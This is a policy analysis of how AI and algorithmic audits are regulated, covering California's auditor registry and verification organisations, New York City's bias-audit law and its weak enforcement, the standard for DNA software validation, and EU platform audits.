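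The clause on standards is even weaker. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards that suit the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". One auditor might choose ISO/IEC 42001, under which the vendor could pass with an impact ratio limit of 0.6. Another might conclude that no appropriate standard exists for résumé screeners and use its own method. Both could reasonably claim to have followed the law.

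The auditor's report must state its scope, its results and the evidence behind them, and suggest fixes for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The Illinois list has nothing quite like this valuable requirement. If the vendor had no ethnicity data for 40% of applicants, the auditor would have to disclose that, and readers would know to treat the selection rates with caution. The report doesn't have to name the standard the auditor used, although the procedure on file with the state should give some idea of it.

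The auditor gives the report to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The vendor could tell customers that a registered auditor had examined its controls without showing them the page on limitations. A second employer considering the screener could ask for the full report and refuse to buy if the vendor withheld it, but the 500 applicants have no such bargaining power.

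Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could check how the auditor reached a result long after the vendor had replaced the software. Illinois instead requires the developer to keep the report and lets it stop the auditor from keeping anything else.

#### The accountants' exemption

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but California treats them as meeting AB 1405's rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's existing rules, including the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

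This spares accountants from following two overlapping sets of rules, and their own rules are older and more detailed than those in AB 1405. It also means that the auditors with the clearest standards have the training least related to machine learning. An accountant knows how to test whether a control operated all year, but an accounting firm would need to bring in a statistician to determine whether the control would detect a biased model.

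For other auditors, a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. The agency must first give notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an audit firm may not retaliate against employees who do so. These reports may be the main form of supervision, since the law doesn't require routine inspections of auditors' work.

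### California's voluntary verification organisations

SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, lets the Government Operations Agency give some auditors a higher status by designating them "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. To qualify, an auditor must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for those assessments. By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

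The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to accreditation than AB 1405 does, because a state agency judges whether each applicant is competent and independent. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, so the agency can look at the tests before it designates anyone. But each applicant proposes its own tests, and nothing requires two IVOs that assess résumé screeners to calculate the same ratio.

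Under SB 813, an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but no terms that tie any payment to the results. The market-rate limit improves a little on the Illinois rule, since an unusually generous fee could be a disguised reward. Neither law deals with the hope of winning next year's contract, which can influence an auditor as much as a bonus. SB 813 does add a broader criterion that the IVO should be free from the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

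Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. It doesn't have to report its assessment findings, so the public may not learn which systems did badly. The IVO may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions in any published version, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years.

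SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit before it develops or uses an AI system in California. Companies might do so anyway to reassure customers or insurers, or in case they are later sued.

Suppose a patient sues a developer, claiming that its medical AI system caused an injury. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version of the bill, under which certification of the system would have created a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, leaving the patient to overcome it. The enacted law drops the presumption and makes an audit performed under a standard identified through the new scheme "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The patient can therefore answer the developer's audit evidence by showing what the auditor didn't check.

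Dropping the presumption was sensible, because a presumption would have given even the cheapest acceptable certificate great weight in court when nobody could say with much confidence what a certificate proved. The surviving clause oddly gives weight to the fact that an audit took place but doesn't mention whether the system passed. It is also unclear which standards will count, because under SB 813 the agency is to identify existing standards while it develops criteria for auditors, but doesn't have to adopt any of them as the correct way to audit a system.

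### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

At the federal level, the largest developers have made a promise about audits that is much shorter than any of these laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach as self-regulatory.

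The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether those controls are effective. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it.

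The accord's board committee is a useful idea that the Illinois audit provisions lack. Under those provisions, nobody above the managers who commissioned the report need hear an auditor's bad news before publication. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

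Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but a comparison with California's AB 1405 confirms her criticism. Under the accord, a firm that had designed a developer's safety controls could audit them if both sides were willing to call it independent. AB 1405's rule against self-review would stop the firm from doing a covered audit of its own design.

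She also argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. The state laws only touch on these skills, and AB 1405's collective test allows a mixed team but doesn't require one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a section on "independent verification organization audits and assessments". "Independent verification organization" is California's term. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill from July, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full name.

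A federal law could replace some of the work under SB 315, because developers can comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. The accord would be unlikely to qualify because it doesn't define the auditor.

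### Whether California is registering auditors too early

The Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce have objected to registering AI auditors before standards for their work exist. The wording of AB 1405, which refers to standards being "available", partly supports their objection.

The main danger of registration is that people will mistake it for a sign of quality. AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number clearly on all advertising for covered audits, but the statement that registration isn't an endorsement only has to appear on the agency's website. A buyer who sees "California registered AI auditor no. 214" in a brochure will reasonably assume that the state has checked the auditor's work, when the agency may have checked only that the form was complete. Auditors could therefore use the number for audit-washing.

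Enforcement is also a problem. The agency can easily establish that an auditor failed to sign a report or had recently worked on the system, but disciplining an auditor for choosing a poor metric will be much harder when no standard identifies a better one.

Most of AB 1405 doesn't depend on technical standards. An auditor shouldn't audit its own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or hide gaps in its evidence, whatever researchers conclude about impact ratios. Delaying these rules until the metrics are settled would leave buyers with less protection in the meantime and wouldn't produce the metrics any sooner.

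The registry might help to produce standards. Every auditor must file its procedure and the standards it refers to, so by 2029 the state should have the first broad collection of what AI auditors say they do. If twenty firms that audit hiring tools use twenty different methods, the filings will show it, unless the firms redact too much. Financial auditing also developed in this order, but its standards took a long time.

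The timetable weakens the objection further. California won't require registration until 2029, a year after the deadline for SB 813's criteria, and private bodies are already working on standards. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and a body called AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, even if there is no agreed method for them by then.

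On balance, the objection is a good reason not to treat registration as proof of competence, but it is a weak argument against the conflict rules. California could answer most of the objection with two small changes. It could require advertisements to carry the non-endorsement statement next to the registration number, and require each report to name the standard the auditor followed or state that the auditor found none.

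The larger gap is that nobody has ongoing responsibility for writing audit standards. David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent body for this in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), partly because they worried that separate efforts would produce inconsistent rules that auditors ignore. A board could revise a test when researchers found a flaw in it, without waiting for a legislature.

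California came close to creating something similar. A later draft of SB 813, also in CalMatters' record of the bill, would have set up a state commission and had it, or another new commission, develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems. Legislators removed the commission and narrowed the task. Under the enacted version, the Government Operations Agency sets criteria for choosing IVOs, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

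Those engineers know the systems best, but their employers would be subject to the resulting audits. This difficulty would be more acute for a standards board, because it would decide what counts as passing. The agency could already do part of a board's job under its existing powers. AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence and conduct, and regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law. It is much less clear that these powers would let it tell an auditor which test to run on a résumé screener.

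## What happened when New York made bias audits compulsory

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, who must calculate impact ratios in a prescribed way. No earlier law anywhere had required bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and left the details to the agency that enforces it, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency set them out in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two drafts and two public hearings.

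### Which tools the law covers

The statute, as quoted in OnLabor's *New York City Takes First Step Towards Regulating Automated Hiring*, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, for example by a recruiter. A computer must also have helped to choose the tool's inputs and their weights. The law therefore does not cover a filter that rejects people without a degree because a manager typed in that rule.

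If a recruiter sees only the people the résumé screener selects, the employer is relying on the screener's output alone, so the law applies even though a human makes the final choice. The employer could instead add up three marks, with the screener's score counting for 40%, a recruiter's reading of the résumé for 40% and a skills test for 20%. It would then need no audit, because the score wouldn't outweigh every other criterion. If the score counted for 41% and the recruiter's reading for 39%, the employer would need an audit, although it would probably interview almost the same people.

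Employers decide for themselves which side of this line they are on. They file nothing with the city, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging their decision. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone could apply to two employers that use the same vendor's tool and find an audit at only one of them, purely because they describe their internal procedures differently.

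### Who may audit, and what they calculate

The rules exclude any auditor who has ever helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The ban on past developers has no time limit, whereas California's lasts 12 months. The rules also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But they set no minimum qualifications or experience, and they let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

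For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for 23 groups: the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories that employers report to the EEOC, and the 14 combinations of the two. The combinations matter because a tool can select women and Black applicants at reasonable rates overall and still reject most Black women.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who scored above that median. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio.

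Comparing how often each group scores above the median can hide a disparity among the applicants an employer selects. Suppose a screener scored 500 applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and the employer sent the top 142 to a recruiter. If 205 people from group A and 45 from group B scored above the median, the scoring rates are 51% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.88. If the top 142 included 120 people from group A and 22 from group B, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the ratio is 0.73. An audit could follow the rules exactly and publish only the 0.88. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs, and they want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

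An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. In the department's worked example, a résumé screener assesses 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, and only one of its 23 ratios is below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gave them a ratio of 0.789. They are less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have omitted their ratio. Selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90, so the low ratio is weak evidence of bias. But the 2% rule tends to exclude the same few groups from each audit.

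### Whose data, and what the employer posts

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The data can come from several employers, and an employer may rely on other companies' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, so an employer that adds its 500 applicants to a pool of 100,000 can post ratios that hardly reflect how it uses the tool.

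The auditor may use test data, meaning any data that isn't historical, only if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rules don't define that phrase. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and describe where it came from.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor may leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the choice is disclosed. They also note that the rules leave auditors, or a future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

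Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit and a summary of the results in a "clear and conspicuous manner" on the employment section of its website. The summary covers the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this information posted for six months after it last uses the tool. It doesn't have to post the full audit, name the auditor or give the tool's version number.

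Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but employers don't have to offer one.

### What the law does not require

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The department's second worked example is an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under the rules, this is a properly conducted audit, and the low ratio has no consequence. The employer could post the table and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

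The law also doesn't require any evidence that a tool identifies good employees. With enough applicants, a program that picked names at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00. And because the audit only has to compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, it could show no disparity for a tool that rejected everyone over 50 or everyone who mentioned a disability.

The law is meant to reduce bias through publicity. Applicants are supposed to read the audit results and avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. This depends on employers posting their audits and applicants finding them.

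### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for bias audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched as job seekers would, between October 24 and November 9, 2023, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers posting both.

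| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample came mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits to the list they sampled from, so the 5% is probably higher than a purely random sample of similar employers would have given. The figure for notices could be too low, because the students never submitted applications and an employer may send its notice by email.

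The documents were hard to find, even for trained searchers. In unsuccessful searches, students typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages. Employers put the audits in website footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Of the documents that students thought might be bias audits, only 31% were. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool.

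In a follow-up survey, Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours trying to collect every published audit from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors rather than employers. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

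Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. (Their paper also puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, which doesn't quite match.) Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the gap arises because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. If 2% of ratios were low and they fell at random, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would still contain a low one. The later study also covered more audits over a longer period. All of its low ratios appeared when auditors split applicants by race or by race and sex together, and none when they compared men with women overall.

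Auditors did not even calculate impact ratios the same way. Under the rules, they divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one above 1. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, on HireVue's tools, and combined data in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected. Another audit excluded groups that made up less than 2% of the data from the comparison but still reported a ratio for one of them.

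Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the rest used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't show whether the tool was biased. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

#### Applicants whose group is unknown

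Missing demographic data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor didn't know, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered everyone else. The rules require auditors to count these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

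s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower end assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all, while the upper end assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the screener had also assessed 20 people of unknown group. Group B's selection rate could then be from 22/120 to 42/120, or 18% to 35%. The researchers' method holds group A's rate at 30%, so group B's impact ratio could be from 0.61 to 1.17. The 20 unknown people, out of 520 assessed, could therefore turn a worrying result into a good one or make it considerably worse.

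On this basis, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants whose race or sex is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. They argue that this assumption is probably wrong too, so the true figure remains unknown.

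It would help a good deal if the employer also published how many of the 20 the screener selected, which it already knows. If the screener selected six, group B's ratio can only be between 0.64 and 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate selection rates for people whose group is unknown, which the city doesn't require.

#### Dates, duplicates and claims

Although the rules require employers to post the date they began using a tool, the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits, and they couldn't identify the job for 62%. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

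Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some identical results. This may be because the audits used pooled data, which the rules allow. But a reader who wants to know how Pfizer's use of a tool affects applicants learns little from figures that also appear under Burlington's name.

Vendors and auditors still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote in the public version of its audit that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but that version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These practices clearly make audit-washing possible, and the city's rules allow most of them.

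### How the city enforced the law

The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but it barely used this power for two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

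The department had mainly waited for complaints, and it received two, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Most applicants wouldn't have known they had anything to complain about, since they can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

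The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Nobody has adjudicated the 17 potential violations, and they may not belong to 17 different companies. All 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison shows that city staff missed faults in the audits they read, but not how many employers posted nothing when they should have. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. DCI could gain from stricter enforcement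 but could also face more scrutiny.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely with help from the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

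The department's first answer is hard to accept. Most test complaints were misdirected, and its staff looked only at employers that had posted something, so it could hardly have seen evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The city has shown more interest in enforcement in 2026. A bill that Hoodline reported on in May would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department to run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement actions. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, citing more funding and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. A complaint portal would help applicants who suspect a violation, but it wouldn't show them which tools an employer uses or how the employer weighs the results.

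### Why so few audits appeared

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no sign of compliance but can't tell whether the law applied to the employer. A finding of null compliance doesn't show whether the employer broke the law, because several quite different kinds of employer look the same from outside.

| What the employer did | What a visitor to its website finds | Is it lawful? |
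|---|---|---|
| Used no automated tool | No audit | Yes |
| Used a tool but gave its score no decisive weight | No audit | Yes |
| Used a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | No audit | No |
| Used a covered tool and never sought an audit | No audit | No |
| Got an audit of a covered tool and kept it private | No audit | No |
| Posted an audit on an obscure page | Often no audit | Doubtful, since the posting must be conspicuous |

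A shortage of auditors might have kept numbers low in the first months, but it is a weaker explanation for the later study's finding that only 31 organisations had published audits after 16 months. Some of the missing audits were on pages that are hard to find, as the two that turned up in the survey suggest, but Gerchick and colleagues searched on and off for more than a year and still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure non-compliance. Such software doesn't necessarily score anyone, and an employer can use it without coming under the law.

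Some employers seem to have stopped using the hiring tools in New York, though nobody has counted how many. One told the Cornell researchers that it had, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a similar reaction.

The best direct evidence suggests that the law's scope is the explanation. Of the 26 employers who answered the survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and the rules make that easy to conclude. But most employers didn't reply, and those who believed they were exempt risked the least by answering. The survey also didn't establish whether the 23 were right. An employer that had misread the rules could have given the same answer as one that had deliberately lowered the weight of its tool's score to 40% to stay outside them.

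Legal caution probably explains some of the rest. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.73 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. One that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but only if the city notices, and for two years the city hardly checked. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that posting nothing would cost less. In a companion interview study, auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

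More than half of the published audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, so fear of lawsuits can't have suppressed every bad result. Vendors posted some of those audits, and a vendor is usually less exposed to lawsuits than the employer that rejected the applicant. The published ratios are best treated as a self-selected sample that probably makes hiring tools look fairer than they are, though nobody can estimate by how much from the published audits alone.

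On this evidence, the scope rule is likely the largest single reason that employers have no audit posted, and audits that were done but not posted are a smaller one. It is still unknown how many of these employers are breaking the law. Searching more websites wouldn't answer that, because it depends on internal information about which tools companies use, how much weight they give the scores, and whether they have an unpublished audit. City investigators could ask for this information. The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations, but without a process for finding violations on its own, it will mostly use them on employers that have posted an audit or attracted a complaint.

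Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove the 40% loophole, but it would also require audits for tools that barely affect decisions. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. Even with both changes, an employer that uses no covered tool would look the same as one that ignores the law, unless every employer had to file a statement saying whether it uses such a tool.

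## How the wording of an audit standard shapes the audits made under it

New York's rules prescribed one calculation and left much of the rest of the audit unspecified. A full audit standard covers more, including which cases to test, what counts as acceptable and what the report must contain. US crime laboratories have had such a standard since 2020 for software that analyses DNA. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five published audit reports with this standard and concluded that all five could count as compliant while falling well short of its aims.

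### The DNA software and its standard

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person. Laboratories use it for difficult samples, such as a swab from a shoe that carries several people's DNA. An analyst enters the sample and the suspect's DNA profile, along with some judgments, most importantly an estimate of how many people contributed DNA to the sample.

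The software returns a likelihood ratio. For a three-person mixture, this might be the probability of the DNA results if the suspect and two strangers contributed, divided by their probability if three strangers did. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable in the first case, while a ratio below 1 is evidence against the suspect having contributed. A high ratio for someone who contributed nothing is a false positive, and it could help convict an innocent person. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it.

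Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to validate it on samples whose contributors are already known, to learn which kinds of sample it handles well enough. Jin and colleagues treat these validations as audits. This is a loose use of the word, because the laboratory wants to use the software it is checking, but an employer that commissions an audit of its own résumé screener is in a similar position. Courts also rely on the results. In *United States v. Ortiz*, a federal court excluded the software's output because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with professional standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

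The standard, ASB 018, is named after the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, which published it. Jin and colleagues found five public validation reports, totaling more than 280 pages, all on versions of STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police.

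The team first listed every sentence in ASB 018 that contains the word "shall" and turned each into the most lenient question its wording allowed. Each report contained something that answered every question. The team then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet. It found gaps between those aims and the reports at all five stages of an audit that it examined: scope, criteria, testing, judgment and communication.

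### What the laboratories did

Validation under ASB 018 is meant to test the whole process that produces a likelihood ratio, including the analyst. Palm Beach and Maryland instead gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of those the software's result then wrongly counted against a real contributor. According to the report on those tests, a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and correct them, but no experiment tested this. A memo indicates that the software's developer supplied the summary and data files for Colorado's validation, so the laboratory's own staff may have had little part in it.

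The laboratories rarely said in advance what performance they would accept. Maryland's false positive rate reached 1.3% in some tests and its false negative rate reached 16%, yet the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had set no limit on either rate, so it could have reached the same conclusion with a rate of 30%.

Testing was often narrow. The accuracy tests in all five reports used only single-person samples, the easiest kind, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under ASB 018. To check how much the ratio varies when the software runs repeatedly on the same data, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York, in 2021, used eight samples, but neither explained why its number was enough.

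The most serious gap is that none of the five reports used observed errors to rule out any type of DNA sample. New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Some laboratories decided to call ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, inconclusive, but a false positive above 1,000 could still reach a jury.

An outsider would struggle to check much of this. The 2016 report states that people who had contributed no DNA received very low or zero ratios, but its scatterplots show several false positives. It doesn't give the exact values.

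### How the wording allowed it

Much of the trouble comes from a few verbs and adjectives. The middle column below gives the lenient readings that Jin and colleagues used.

| What ASB 018 requires | The least that satisfies it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Cover each one somewhere in the report | An acceptable error rate |
| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | Change one input in one experiment | The effect of users' mistakes on error rates |
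| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Look at their effect on any aspect of the software's behaviour | A measurement of that effect on error rates |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test two samples that differ in some relevant way | A minimum number, or a duty to justify the number |
| Test samples that represent the laboratory's casework | Include a range of samples | A duty to write down the range of casework first |
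| Document and keep the validation | Have a report | A list of what the report must contain |

Splitting related issues into separate clauses did as much harm as the vague wording. Because one clause covers error rates and another covers user inputs, a laboratory can measure error rates using the correct number of contributors, then separately enter a wrong number and see how the ratio changes. This satisfies both clauses without showing how often the software errs when an analyst guesses that number wrong, which a defendant would want to know.

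Some of the standard's best ideas are missing from its binding clauses. Its definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires the laboratory to write any. According to the factsheet, a validation should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works, but a laboratory has to comply only with the standard, which doesn't define "limitations" or require a list of them. The standard says that laboratories "shall" keep their records, but it uses the weaker phrase "incumbent upon" for making those records useful to outsiders. Laboratories cannot violate the two clauses that limit validation to conditions the developer has tested, because ASB 018 defines developer testing so broadly that a laboratory's own tests can count.

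The five reports, from four laboratories, are a small sample of the hundred or so that Jin and colleagues expect exist. All five concern one product, whose developers supply a reporting template, so some of the shared faults may come from the template. Three of the reports predate ASB 018, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance with it. The study therefore can't show that the standard made validations worse or failed to improve them. It does show that these laboratories could have claimed compliance without changing much.

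The lenient reading was also deliberate. An accreditation body might read "sufficient" more strictly and fail some of the five. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software, so they know it unusually well and may be inclined to criticize it. But the central finding holds under either reading, because a judge who hears that a validation complied with ASB 018 can't tell whether the laboratory read the standard strictly or leniently.

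Jin and colleagues make three recommendations to people who write audit standards. The first is to spell out the result they want at each stage of the audit and check the draft against it. The second is to state who does what, the minimum each must do, and any step that a later one depends on. The third is to include people other than the standard's users in the drafting, because laboratories, unlike defence lawyers, will naturally ask for flexibility.

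Under the second recommendation, ASB 018 could still let each laboratory choose its own acceptable error rate, as long as the laboratory wrote the rate down before testing.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a larger test, with several audit firms, several rounds of reports and more detailed rules. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, so the rules now cover a general-purpose AI service.

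The independence rules bar an auditor that has sold the platform related services, such as consultancy on the matters under audit, in the 12 months before the audit. The auditor must also promise not to sell it such services in the 12 months after, and fees can't depend on the result. The rules are weaker on subcontracting. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions whether a large firm that hires a small specialist would faithfully pass on the specialist's negative opinion.

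Delegated Regulation 2024/436 adds a requirement that auditors reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. Auditors must also plan their tests around audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

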